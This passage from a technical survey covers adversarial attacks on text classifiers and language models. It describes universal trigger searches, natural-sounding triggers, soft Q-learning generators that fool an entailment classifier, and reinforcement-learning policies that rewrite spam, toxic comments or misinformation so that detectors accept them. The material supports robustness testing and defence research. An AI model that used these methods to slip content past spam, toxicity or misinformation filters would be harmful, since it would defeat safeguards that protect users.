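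Soor and colleagues also barred the label words from the suffix, because a suffix containing "yes" could give the model an answer. They trained suffixes of 4 to 10 tokens against three small language models used as classifiers, and report lower accuracy across five tasks. Some of the models were inaccurate even without a suffix. TinyLlama scored 45% on two-way sentiment without examples in its prompt, which is worse than guessing, so a further drop would be little evidence about robustness.

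### Making triggers read like English

Nonsense triggers are easy to spot. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) calculated that the three words in "zoning tapping fiennes" have an average frequency of 14 in the film-review data, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews. A filter could reject the trigger by word frequency alone.

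Song's group therefore searched among the outputs of a text generator that had learned from a large collection of ordinary sentences. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the noise vector $n$, into a short phrase. The tester puts the phrase in front of a batch of inputs, computes the classifier's loss for the correct label, and follows the gradient back through the generator to the noise vector:

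$$n \leftarrow \Pi\big[\,n + \eta\,\nabla_n \mathcal{L}\,\big]$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $\Pi$ pulls the vector back whenever it moves farther than 10 from its starting point. Without this limit, the search could reach noise vectors unlike any the generator saw in training, and the phrases would turn into gibberish. The researchers ran 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points. They then chose the phrase with the lowest sum of classifier accuracy and 0.05 times the phrase's loss under the language model GPT-2, which is lower for more predictable text.

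They also tested two methods that use no gradients. One tried 256 random word sequences and the other tried 256 unoptimised phrases from the generator, and each kept the candidate that lowered accuracy most. The table gives the classifier's accuracy with five-word triggers.

| Search | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 89.0% | 82.6% | 89.8% | 86.5% | 79.8% |
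| Best of 256 random sequences | 47.2% | 23.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 53.4% |
| Best of 256 generated phrases | 50.3% | 43.8% | 0.0% | 13.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient search, natural phrases | 25.9% | 17.1% | 0.03% | 2.3% | 40.1% |
| Wallace's gradient search | 10.7% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.4% |

Gradients made a large difference on film reviews and on Contradiction pairs. They were unnecessary on Entailment pairs, where the best of 256 random sequences already brought accuracy to zero. The near-zero NLI results of 2019 are therefore poor evidence that the search works well. The search also does not always find the best trigger. Wallace's method left accuracy on positive reviews at 15.5% with eight-word triggers, higher than with five-word ones.

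The natural triggers were less effective than Wallace's on most measures of accuracy but were harder to detect. Raters who compared the triggers on their own found the new ones more natural in 78% of judgements and the old ones in 11%. With the triggers attached to real texts, the figures were 61% and 22%. When raters judged texts one at a time, they called 44% of those with the new triggers natural and 23% of those with the old ones, compared with 83% of unaltered texts. Two grammar checkers found slightly fewer errors in the new sentiment triggers than in the old ones. One found 12.5 errors per 100 words instead of 15.6, and the other found 21.9 instead of 28.1.

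Natural wording can make the test less valid, because a phrase that makes sense can also change the correct answer. "He was jailed" reduced accuracy on Entailment pairs to 0.06%, but few premises support that claim, so many of the changed answers may be right. "There is no", the three-word trigger for Neutral pairs, is a plain negation. The sentiment trigger "combined energy efficiency" is more convincing because it doesn't describe a film, yet it reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 82.6% to 20.0%. Wallace's method reduced accuracy further in the same test, to 9.1%, but its trigger, "vividly riveting soar", reads like praise even though the researchers had excluded a list of sentiment words.

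### Later triggers and newer models

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, tried to get readable triggers by adding filters to Wallace's published code. For each of three positions, their search takes 100 candidates from the gradient estimate and keeps those that fit a common grammatical pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun. A beam search then balances the classifier's loss against the phrase's predictability under GPT-2. The paper reports that accuracy fell from 91% to 4% on positive film reviews and from 89% to 12% on negative ones.

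These figures do not show that the method improves on the earlier ones, because the search could use sentiment words. One of its triggers for positive reviews is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and one for negative reviews is "wondrously radiant vitality". A classifier that changes its answer when such a phrase is added may be responding reasonably to mixed evidence. The paper's unfiltered gradient baseline also found openly negative words and reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 8.6%, while Wallace's original three-word trigger, found with sentiment words banned, reduced it only to 29.1%. The accuracies also come from the development set, which Wallace's method uses for the search.

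Random search, one of the paper's simple baselines, reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 11.3%, close to the gradient search's result, probably because insulting words are easy to find when the search is free to use them. The gap was wider on negative reviews, where random search reduced accuracy to 20.3% and gradient search to 9.3%. In NLI, adding the hand-picked word "spaghetti" in front of Entailment hypotheses cut accuracy from 91% to 20%.

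Arockiaraj and colleagues also retrained the classifier for 100 rounds, each time generating new triggers and adding them to training reviews. Accuracy on attacked negative reviews rose to 49%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed above 80%. The starting accuracy on attacked reviews is unclear because the abstract gives 12% and the results table gives 3%.

The 2019 method has done poorly on more recent language models. *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using nine benchmarks that included mathematics and general knowledge. On average, its triggers raised the models' scores by 0.4 points, while fixed suffixes from a generator trained with reinforcement learning lowered them by 40.2 points. Each method kept its own objective, so the gap does not measure the value of reinforcement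 learning alone. The first-order estimate still works on these models. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a later search that also uses gradients to shortlist tokens, lowered the scores by 24.3 points in the same comparison.

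## Training a generator from the model's outputs alone

Guo and colleagues trained a generator to write NLI hypotheses without seeing a premise. The only information they used from the target model was the probability it assigned to Entailment. They used soft Q-learning, a method first tried on simulated robots, because the two usual forms of reinforcement learning work poorly for generating text when the reward comes only at the end.

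### One reward for a whole text

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of choices. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the finished text is a trajectory. Let $w_1,\dots,w_T$ be the tokens of a text and $s_t$ the state just before token $w_t$. Adding $w_t$ to $s_t$ always gives the same next state.

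The classifier scores only complete hypotheses, so the reward $r_t$ is zero for every token except the last, which receives the reward $R$ for the whole text. The credit assignment problem is the task of dividing $R$ among the tokens.

One way to assign credit is to learn Q-values. The Q-value of a token is the average future reward the generator would earn after adding that token to the text so far. Suppose the generator has written "a man is" and the next token is "outside". If the finished text would earn a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the Q-value of "outside" is 0.5.

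### Why policy gradient stalls

Policy gradient does not need Q-values, but it learns nothing from a text with zero reward.

*I-SDPO* (2026) gives the chance that all $K$ samples in a group fail as $(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is each sample's probability of success. With 16 samples, that is 18.5% when $p$ is 0.1 and 0.33% when $p$ is 0.3. If an untrained generator picks tokens at random, 99.998% of groups of 16 would contain no success even if one text in a million fooled the classifier.

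Generators that already write well can have the same trouble. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) trained a language model on programming problems, with four attempts per group, and found that 74% of the groups gave no learning signal. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) explains that a model can still make progress on such problems indirectly, by learning from problems of medium difficulty. A generator of universal attacks can't do this, because it receives no input and so has only one problem to work on.

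Soft-label access makes the reward less sparse. Two gibberish texts might get entailment probabilities of 3% and 4%, which gives the generator a difference to learn from. But plain policy gradient raises the probability of both texts, and the one-point difference is easily lost in sampling noise. Guo and colleagues tried policy gradient from scratch on E2E, a dataset for turning facts about a restaurant into a sentence. The reward was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for phrases shared with a reference text. The generator scored 0.00, compared with 41.75 for one that learned to imitate the human sentences.

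The usual remedy is to start with imitation, also called maximum likelihood training, and switch to policy gradient once the generator writes readable text. Starting with imitation limits what the search can find. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out that the generator then mostly samples what imitation has already made likely. If the key phrase of an attack has a probability of one in a million after imitation, the chance that it appears in 100,000 samples is less than 10%.

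Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) used policy gradient to adapt a translation model to a new kind of text, which raised its BLEU score from 20.35 to 22.62. Subtracting the average reward from each reward, a standard way to reduce noise, raised the score to 24.53. A constant reward brought no gain, so the improvement came from what the reward measured. Policy gradient after imitation is therefore a reasonable baseline for any new method, but its results depend on which version of policy gradient is used.

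### Why ordinary Q-learning is unstable and slow

Q-learning trains a network to predict Q-values and then writes the token with the highest one. It rests on a rule that the best possible values, $Q^*$, must satisfy:

$$Q^*(s_t,w_t) = r_t + \max_{w} Q^*(s_{t+1},w).$$

In Q-learning, the value of a token is its immediate reward plus the value of the best token that can follow. (All formulas here leave out the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.) For each token in a text, training computes this sum from the network's current predictions and moves the token's predicted value towards it. The text can come from any source, including a collection written by people, so Q-learning is an off-policy method. Policy gradient is on-policy because it needs fresh samples from the current generator.

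The reward $r_t$ is zero for every token but the last, so the network learns from its own guess about the next token. If a ten-token text earns a reward of 1 and all predictions start at zero, only the tenth token's value changes in the first round. The ninth token's value changes in the second round, and the first token's value doesn't change until the tenth. Errors spread backward in the same way. They tend to be overestimates, because the highest of many thousands of noisy guesses is probably too high.

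A large vocabulary causes another problem. Each training step directly corrects the value of only the token that came next, out of as many as a million in Guo and colleagues' example. The other values change only as a side effect, through the weights they share.

Q-learning also suits this task badly because a generator that receives no input and always writes the highest-valued token produces the same text every time. Training it would take a lot of computation to find a single trigger.

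### Rewarding randomness

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, introduced soft Q-learning for simulated swimming and walking robots. They wanted a policy that learns all the ways of doing a task instead of only the best one, partly because such a policy explores better when several different solutions exist. They therefore added a term for randomness to the objective. For text, with the reward at the end, it becomes

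$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R + \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_w \pi(w)\log \pi(w).$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is zero when the policy always picks the same token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. Because the sum covers the whole text, the objective can favor a token that leaves many good continuations open. Scaling all rewards has the same effect as changing $\alpha$, so Guo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and adjust the reward scale instead.

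The best policy for this objective has a simple form. Consider a single choice between tokens with values $Q(w)$, and define

$$V = \log\sum_w e^{Q(w)}, \qquad p(w) = e^{Q(w)-V}.$$

The probabilities $p(w)$ add up to one, and taking logarithms gives $Q(w) = V + \log p(w)$. Substituting this into the objective for one choice gives

$$\sum_w \pi(w)\big[Q(w)-\log \pi(w)\big] = V - \sum_w \pi(w)\log\frac{\pi(w)}{p(w)}.$$

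The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ is from $p$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best policy is therefore $p$, which achieves $V$.

Suppose there are two possible tokens, A with a Q-value of 2 and B with a Q-value of 0. Then $e^2 = 7.389$ and $e^0 = 1$, which add up to 8.389. Token A gets probability 7.389/8.389 = 0.881 and B gets 0.119. The state value is $\log 8.389 = 2.127$.

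| Policy | Average Q-value | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 |
| A and B equally often | 1.000 | 0.693 | 1.693 |
| A 88.1%, B 11.9% | 1.762 | 0.365 | 2.127 |

Ordinary Q-learning would use the first policy. The third policy earns 0.238 less reward than the first but has 0.365 more entropy. Doubling the reward changes the Q-values to 4 and 0 and raises the probability of A to 98.2%, so a larger reward scale makes the policy less random.

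### Logits as Q-values

Every language model already computes probabilities with the formula for $p(w)$, but with logits, the scores its last layer gives to the tokens, in place of Q-values. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the logits as Q-values, so an ordinary text generator needs no extra parts.

In an ordinary language model, adding 5 to every logit has no effect, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logits are Q-values, the same change raises $V$ by 5, which means predicting a much higher future reward. Training therefore has to get the probabilities right and also make these predictions match the rewards that texts actually receive.

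### One-step consistency

In soft Q-learning, the best value of a token is its reward plus the soft value of the next state, $Q^*(s_t,w_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$. The best policy also satisfies $\log\pi^*(w_t\mid s_t) = Q^*(s_t,w_t) - V^*(s_t)$. Combining the two gives

$$V^*(s_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - \log \pi^*(w_t\mid s_t).$$

*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) proved that this equation holds for every token in every state, including bad tokens, and, conversely, that any policy and values satisfying it everywhere are optimal. A learner can therefore find the optimal policy by learning to satisfy the equation.

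The two-token example shows why the equation holds even for bad tokens. Let A and B be possible last tokens, so that $V^*(s_{t+1})$ is zero and the Q-values are the final rewards. For A, the right-hand side is 2 plus 0.127, the negative logarithm of A's probability, 0.881. For B, it is 0 plus 2.127, the negative logarithm of B's probability. Both sums equal 2.127. In ordinary Q-learning, the equation has no logarithm and fails for B, because the state has value 2 but a text that ends in B gets reward 0. The soft version can therefore learn from a text that somebody else wrote, even if the generator would rarely make the same choices.

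Guo and colleagues turn the equation into a loss, half the square of the gap between its two sides:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} = \tfrac12\big(r_t + \bar V(s_{t+1}) - \bar V(s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(w_t\mid s_t)\big)^2.$$

The bar over $V$ means that the value comes from a slow copy of the generator. The literature calls this copy the target network, although it has nothing to do with the target model under attack. If the generator supplied its own values, every update would also shift the number it was trying to match. The copy stays fixed during the update and then moves a little towards the generator:

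$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \rho\,\bar\theta + (1-\rho)\,\theta.$$

With $\rho = 0.99$, for instance, it covers 1% of the distance each time.

This loss removes the vocabulary problem. The log-probability of one token depends on the logits of every token, so each update adjusts them all. In the example, increasing the log-probability of A raises A's logit in proportion to 0.119 and lowers B's logit by the same amount.

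The loss also differs from imitation, which always makes the token in the training text more likely. This loss moves the log-probability toward a specific value, so the update makes a human-written text less likely if its reward is low and the generator already produces it too often.

### Carrying the reward back at once

One-step consistency still has the first problem of Q-learning. The training targets for every token but the last come only from the slow copy's predictions, so the reward's effect spreads back one token at a time.

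Nachum and colleagues solved this by adding up the equation along the text. The value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these values cancel. A finished text has a value of zero, which leaves

$$V^*(s_t) = R - \sum_{l=t}^{T}\log\pi^*(w_l\mid s_l).$$

They call training on such sums path consistency learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, describes soft Q-learning as the one-step special case of this method. Ordinary Q-learning has no sound multi-step equivalent, because the rewards that follow a poor choice don't show the value of the best one.

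The multi-step loss that Guo and colleagues use is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = \tfrac12\,C^2, \qquad C = R - \bar V(s_t) - \sum_{l=t}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(w_l\mid s_l).$$

The residual $C$ contains the real reward whatever the position $t$, so the first token learns from it as directly as the last.

Suppose two tokens remain, with log-probabilities of −1.2 and −0.7. The slow copy gives the current state a value of 1.0, and the finished text earns a reward of 2. Then

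$$C = 2 - 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.7 = 2.9, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = \tfrac12 \times 2.9^2 = 4.205.$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to each log-probability is $-C$, or −2.9. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it makes both tokens more likely. If their probabilities rise from 30% and 50% to 37% and 61%, the log-probabilities become −1.0 and −0.5, the residual falls to 2.5, and the loss falls to 3.125.

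If the text had earned a reward of −2 instead, the residual would have been −1.1 and the update would have made both tokens less likely. This is because the generator currently writes these two tokens 15% of the time, while the consistent probability for the rest of the text, $e^{R-\bar V}$, would be $e^{-3}$, or about 5%.

With a reward of 2, the same formula gives $e^{1}$, or 272%, which is too large for a probability. The value of 1.0 must be too low, because any state from which the generator can reach a reward of 2 has a soft value of at least 2. In Nachum and colleagues' version, a positive residual also raises the value of the starting state directly, whereas in the loss above, the value stays fixed during the update and can change only when the slow copy changes.

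Written as an update, the method looks much like policy gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, C\sum_{l=t}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(w_l\mid s_l).$$

Using the residual in place of the reward has two useful effects. First, the generator can learn from a text that earns no reward. If the value is 1.0 and the generator ends its text in a certain way 61% of the time for zero reward, the residual is about −0.5, and training makes that ending less likely. Second, the residual shrinks as a successful text becomes more probable, so training stops raising the text's probability once it is high enough, whereas plain policy gradient with positive rewards would keep raising it.

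Guo and colleagues tested how much the multi-step loss matters on a related task, in which the generator does see a premise and has to write a hypothesis that follows from it. The reward combined a classifier's entailment score, fluency under GPT-2 and word overlap with the premise. With both losses, the classifier accepted 96.2% of the hypotheses. With the single-step loss alone, it accepted 94.8%, but the generator wrote the same single token for every premise. The generator had, in effect, accidentally found a universal attack on a classifier that the researchers had picked because it was robust. A single token may assert nothing, however, so it is unclear whether it can be a wrong answer.

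### Human text and the generator's own samples

Because consistency holds for any text, the generator can learn from both existing texts and its own. In each round of training, the tester draws a batch of existing texts and has the generator write a second batch. The target model and any other scorers supply the reward for each text. The tester then computes the single-step and multi-step losses on both batches, updates the generator, and updates its slow copy.

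Human text gives the generator readable sentences to learn from while its own samples are still gibberish. On E2E, soft Q-learning from scratch reached a BLEU of 41.70, about the same as imitation (41.75) and slightly below imitation combined with policy gradient (42.26). It learned where policy gradient alone had failed, but it did not improve on imitation when good human examples were available. An attacker has no such examples, because nobody has collected texts that fool the target.

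The generator's own samples matter because human text may contain few attacks. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a generator to write five-token prompts that steer a language model towards a topic such as science. Imitating noisy example prompts gave an average topic score of 32.7. Soft Q-learning on the same examples gave 44.5, and adding the generator's own samples raised the score to 60.8. Policy gradient after imitation scored 64.3, but soft Q-learning scored higher with longer prompts, with 70.6 against 65.4 at ten tokens and 74.6 against 71.7 at fifteen.

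Off-policy training could also save queries by reusing earlier samples. Policy gradient needs new samples after each update, and each sample requires a query. If the target always gives the same output for the same text, the text's reward stays valid, so a tester can store it and train on it again. Nachum and colleagues stored episodes this way and drew those with high rewards more often.

### The attack on an entailment classifier

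The target was a classifier built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. In May 2021, the classifier ranked first among NLI models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The human text was all the hypotheses in MultiNLI, an NLI dataset with more varied sentences than SNLI. The generator had only three layers and represented each token with 64 numbers, while the smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers and uses 768.

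Guo and colleagues computed the reward as a weighted sum:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{entail}} + 5.0\,R_{\text{fluency}} + 5.0\,R_{\text{repeat}}.$$

The first term is the target's entailment score. The second is the log-likelihood of the hypothesis under GPT-2, which is higher for more predictable text. The third penalises repeated tokens, which the researchers found made the hypotheses more readable. The terms have different ranges, so the weights alone do not show which term influenced the generator most.

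The reward for a hypothesis also depends on the premise. Suppose a hypothesis gets an entailment score of 0.9 with half the premises and 0.1 with the other half. The generator's input doesn't distinguish these cases, so the high scores push the hypothesis's log-probability up and the low scores push it down. The two effects balance at the level that matches the average score, 0.5. Training therefore favours hypotheses that work across premises, as the common objective requires, although the reward has no term for universality.

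The researchers compared their method with a generator trained by imitation on the same hypotheses and then by policy gradient, with a similar amount of tuning. They did not compare it with gradient-based triggers, explaining that earlier attacks either worked on one input at a time or, like the method of Wallace and colleagues, did not aim for readable sentences. That is fair for the 2019 triggers, but Song and colleagues had published readable triggers in 2020, so a white-box comparison was possible. Without one, the experiment can't show how much a tester loses by not having the model's weights.

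It also leaves out a baseline that needs little compute, like the random searches that Song and colleagues ran. A tester could have sent a few hundred of the human-written hypotheses to the classifier with many premises and kept the best one. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the generator's training added.

Guo and colleagues measured the trade-off between success and variety in the two generators by varying $p$ in top-p sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. A value of 0.05 almost always gives the most likely token, and 1.0 leaves the generator's probabilities unchanged. They measured variety as the average entropy of the single words and word pairs in the output.

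At every level of variety that both generators reached, the classifier accepted more of the hypotheses from soft Q-learning. The other generator covered only a narrow range and kept producing a small set of hypotheses even at high values of $p$, so the lack of variety came from the generator itself.

For each setting, the researchers drew one hypothesis per premise and averaged the results, because testing every hypothesis on every premise would have taken too many queries. An average of 80% could mean that each hypothesis fools the classifier on 80% of premises, or that four in five hypotheses always fool it and the rest never do. The researchers measured success rates across all the test premises only for the best samples, and soft Q-learning was ahead there too.

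Nobody checked how many of the accepted hypotheses followed from their premises, so the results are weak evidence about the classifier. They are still useful for comparing search methods, because both generators were trained on the same reward and the one trained with soft Q-learning scored higher on it.

The paper does not report how many queries the attack used. MultiNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, so scoring each human hypothesis once would take that many queries, not counting the generator's own samples. That is practical for someone running their own copy of the classifier, as these researchers did, but could be expensive or attract attention on a commercial service. They attacked only this classifier and did not try the hypotheses on another.

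### Mode collapse

The rival's narrow output is an example of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few near-identical texts. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) traces it to the objective itself. Suppose one attack earns a reward of 1.0 and a quite different one earns 0.9. A generator that maximises average reward should write the first every time, since writing the second lowers the average.

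Sampling makes this worse because an attack that happens to turn up early gains probability, so it turns up more often and gains even more. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* predicted that policy gradient would concentrate probability on the most likely tokens in this way, and confirmed it in simulations and in full-scale translation.

Soft Q-learning changes the optimum. Applying the multi-step equation to a whole text shows that the best policy writes it with probability

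$$\pi^*(\text{text}) = e^{R - V^*(s_1)}.$$

A text with a reward of 1.0 is then only $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11, times as likely as one with a reward of 0.9. If these were the only two possible texts, the generator would write the first 52.5% of the time and the second 47.5%.

The protection depends on the reward scale. Multiplying both rewards by 50 makes the gap 5 and gives the better attack 99.3% of the probability, so the generator collapses again. If the scale is too small, the generator writes mostly gibberish, because there are far more gibberish texts than good attacks. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are $10^{20}$ texts of five tokens. Suppose a million of them are good attacks with reward $R$ and the rest earn zero. The optimal generator writes good attacks half the time only if $10^6 e^{R}$ equals $10^{20}$, which requires a reward of about 32. An entailment probability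 never exceeds 1, so a generator rewarded with it alone would write almost pure gibberish. A fluency term helps by giving gibberish a large negative reward.

Guo and colleagues varied the reward scale from 1 to 1,000 on two ordinary text-generation tasks. Soft Q-learning was much less sensitive to the scale than imitation with policy gradient, which tended to collapse at unsuitable scales. They did not repeat this test for the attack.

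The entropy term alone does not explain the variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work showing that an entropy bonus does not prevent collapse once a policy has become confident in a poor solution. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a fixed entropy coefficient is not enough for language models. The version of soft Q-learning that wrote one token for every premise had the same entropy term as the full method. Continued training on human hypotheses may also have helped keep the attack generator's outputs varied, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

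Policy gradient can also keep some variety if the tester penalises the generator for moving away from its starting policy, usually by the KL divergence between the two. In a theoretical study of planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without this penalty, and that the penalty preserved it but reduced training accuracy. The penalty works well only if the starting model is already capable. This is a problem for an attacker, because the starting model imitates ordinary sentences and may give the most effective attacks very little probability.

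Later work has applied the soft approach to larger language models. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained on programming-contest problems with a method that can learn from any text, including samples from earlier in training. The method did better than PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, when only one of ten attempts had to be correct, a measure that rewards variety. Its policies were also more diverse.

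*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that scores for individual outputs cannot reveal collapse, because each output from a collapsed generator scores well, so a tester has to look for it deliberately. Measuring word entropy helps, but it can miss sentences that differ in most of their words and still depend on the same weakness. Guo and colleagues' generator, for example, learned that one hyphenated name raised the entailment score and built successful hypotheses around it. A better check is to replace the name in each sentence with another one and send the sentences to the classifier again. If most of them stop working, the generator has found one attack with many wordings.

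## Learning to edit inputs that the attacker has not seen

The generator that Guo and colleagues trained produces a hypothesis without access to the premise it will be paired with. An editing policy, by contrast, takes each text as input and selects changes to suit it. The tester trains the policy on one set of texts, then runs it on others without further updates.

Maimon and Rokach turned to editing policies because fixed prefixes look unnatural, a problem that universal pixel patterns on images do not have. Synonym replacement had already produced natural-looking attacks on single texts, so the policy in *A universal adversarial policy for text classifiers* edits texts by replacing words with synonyms.

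The published code covers film reviews, toxic comments, medical abstracts and NLI, with BERT as a target on all four and an LSTM on the first three. Its settings are those of Q-learning: a memory of past steps, a second copy of the network that changes less often, and a share of random actions that shrinks during training. The training sets range from 500 to 50,000 texts. Training runs for 25,000 episodes with 500 texts, or about 50 attempts per text, and for 50,000 episodes with 50,000 texts, or about one per text. Generalising from 500 texts therefore reduces the labelled data needed more than it reduces the number of queries, since every episode needs at least one query.

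Maimon and Rokach conclude from this generalisation that universal adversarial patterns exist in text. Success on new texts alone does not show this, because an untrained attacker also succeeds on some of them. Several studies of similar policies measured how much an attacker's success improves with training.

### Rewriting the whole text

The earliest of these policies, in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017), was a network trained to rewrite spam messages so that a spam filter would accept them. It wrote each new message one word at a time instead of choosing from a list of permitted edits. The reward was a weighted average of the filter's probability for "not spam" and the similarity between the original and rewritten messages, as measured by a separate network. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up evidence from single words and ignores their order.

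The network learned to drop words typical of spam or swap them for more neutral ones. Most of the rewrites Wong prints raised the probability of "not spam", but not past 50%. One raised it from 0.008% to 0.2%. Training then collapsed in every run, within one to four passes through the data. Before the network ended up just repeating words, it sometimes wrote strings of business jargon from Enron, the company whose emails supplied the legitimate messages. The filter accepted these with high confidence, although they had nothing to do with the original spam.

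The reward favored strings of jargon over faithful rewrites. Suppose the filter's probability has a weight of 0.9 and similarity a weight of 0.1. A string of jargon with a probability of 0.99 and a similarity of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.891 + 0.010 = 0.901. A faithful rewrite with a probability of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.95 gets 0.009 + 0.095 = 0.104.

Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, started by training a network to paraphrase. They used five million pairs of sentences with the same meaning, some with misspellings added, so that the network could write the next word either whole or letter by letter. Their reward was the sum of one minus the target's probability for the correct label, half of a score for similar meaning, and a quarter of a score for similar spelling. They subtracted from each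 sampled text's reward the reward of the text that the network would write if it always took the most likely word, so a sample became more probable only if it scored higher than that text.

On film reviews, the target's accuracy was 89.95% without an attack. The paraphrasing network alone lowered it to about 56%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 18.5%. On news items, the figures were 89%, 59% and 25%. Annotators labelled 100 successful attacks, and 94.6% of their labels matched the original ones, a high rate for this kind of attack. However, the annotators saw each altered text next to the original and may have given it the original's label. They rated the similarity of the two texts at only 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3.

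### Choosing a word and its replacement

Later designs limited the policy to replacing words, which leaves most of the text intact and makes the set of actions much smaller. In *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020), each action replaces a word with one of its listed substitutes, and the reward is the resulting drop in the probability of the correct label.

With soft-label access, their attacker starts each sentence with equal probabilities for every word and every substitute, learns from the target's outputs, and discards what it has learned before the next sentence, so it is not universal. The researchers also tried starting from a trained policy, but found the gain marginal for the extra time it took.

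With hard-label access, the attacker has more to gain from earlier experience, because every failed attempt gets the same reward of −1. Zang's group therefore trained a policy with soft labels against their own BERT classifier and started attacks on other models from that policy. This required replacing the separate probabilities for each sentence with a table of substitutes shared by all sentences and a small network that can read any sentence. On film-review sentences, this attacker needed an average of 51 queries, against 159 for a search without learning that used the same substitutes. On a commercial sentiment service, the averages were 33 and 49. In another comparison on that service, a genetic algorithm needed slightly fewer queries than the attacker, 29 against 34. The main comparison doesn't include the same attacker without the earlier training, so it is unknown how much of the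 reduction in queries came from earlier texts.

*ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) trains a policy to choose edits that apply to many texts at once. It first lists the words whose deletion most changes the target's output across a whole collection. At each step, the policy picks one of these words, an operation such as a misspelling or a synonym, and a replacement. It then makes that change in every text that contains the word and has not yet fooled the target. The policy never edits web addresses, and for some datasets it also leaves names alone. A candidate with too many language errors or too little similarity to the original earns no reward. A successful candidate earns more if it lowers the target's confidence further and stays closer to the original meaning, and less if it adds errors or changes many words.

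The attack succeeded about as often on held-out texts as on those used in training:

| Texts | Training texts | Held-out texts | TextFooler, held-out texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails (spam) | 33.2% | 31.8% | 21.0% |
| Tweets (spam) | 15.0% | 12.7% | 12.6% |
| Restaurant and shop reviews | 39.4% | 46.2% | 39.3% |
| Toxic comments | 31.2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |

The held-out reviews were probably easier to attack, because TextFooler, which learns nothing between texts, also did better on them (39.3%, up from 33.8%). TextFooler could use only synonyms, which favours ReinforceBug in the comparison, but it was allowed to edit web addresses. It altered most of the addresses in the tweets, which could make a spam message useless to the spammer. ReinforceBug's similarity threshold was 0.60, far below the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues set for whole sentences.

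Texts that ReinforceBug altered to fool one classifier also fooled others trained for the same task between 16% and 72% of the time. Later, *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) presented a paraphrasing policy that itself carries over, which the paper calls universal across classifiers as well as datasets.

### Before and after adaptation

The clearest measurement of what training adds comes from XARELLO. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) introduces this system to test classifiers that detect misinformation. BERT suggests 20 replacements for each token, and each action replaces one token with one of its suggested replacements. An edit that changes the classifier's decision earns a reward of 1. Any other edit earns the amount by which it moved the classifier's probability towards the wrong answer, so the policy gets feedback after every replacement.

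The attacker learns Q-values for these actions in an adaptation phase. It makes 20 passes through the training texts, with five attempts at each text and up to five replacements per attempt. The researchers then freeze the network and attack new texts, starting with short attempts and allowing up to 50 replacements (more for long texts) if those fail. For comparison, they ran the same attack with a network that had not adapted to the target, and they ran BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words with BERT's suggestions but learns nothing from the target. The table gives the share of a BERT classifier's decisions that each attack changed and the average number of queries it used.

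| Task | Before adaptation | After adaptation | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 86.2%, 74 queries | 99.5%, 7 queries | 77.0%, 147 queries |
| Propaganda | 76.9%, 90 queries | 96.2%, 30 queries | 69.7%, 80 queries |
| Rumours | 33.3%, 764 queries | 43.6%, 632 queries | 43.9%, 774 queries |
| Biased news | 56.0%, 600 queries | 58.3%, 564 queries | 96.5%, 648 queries |

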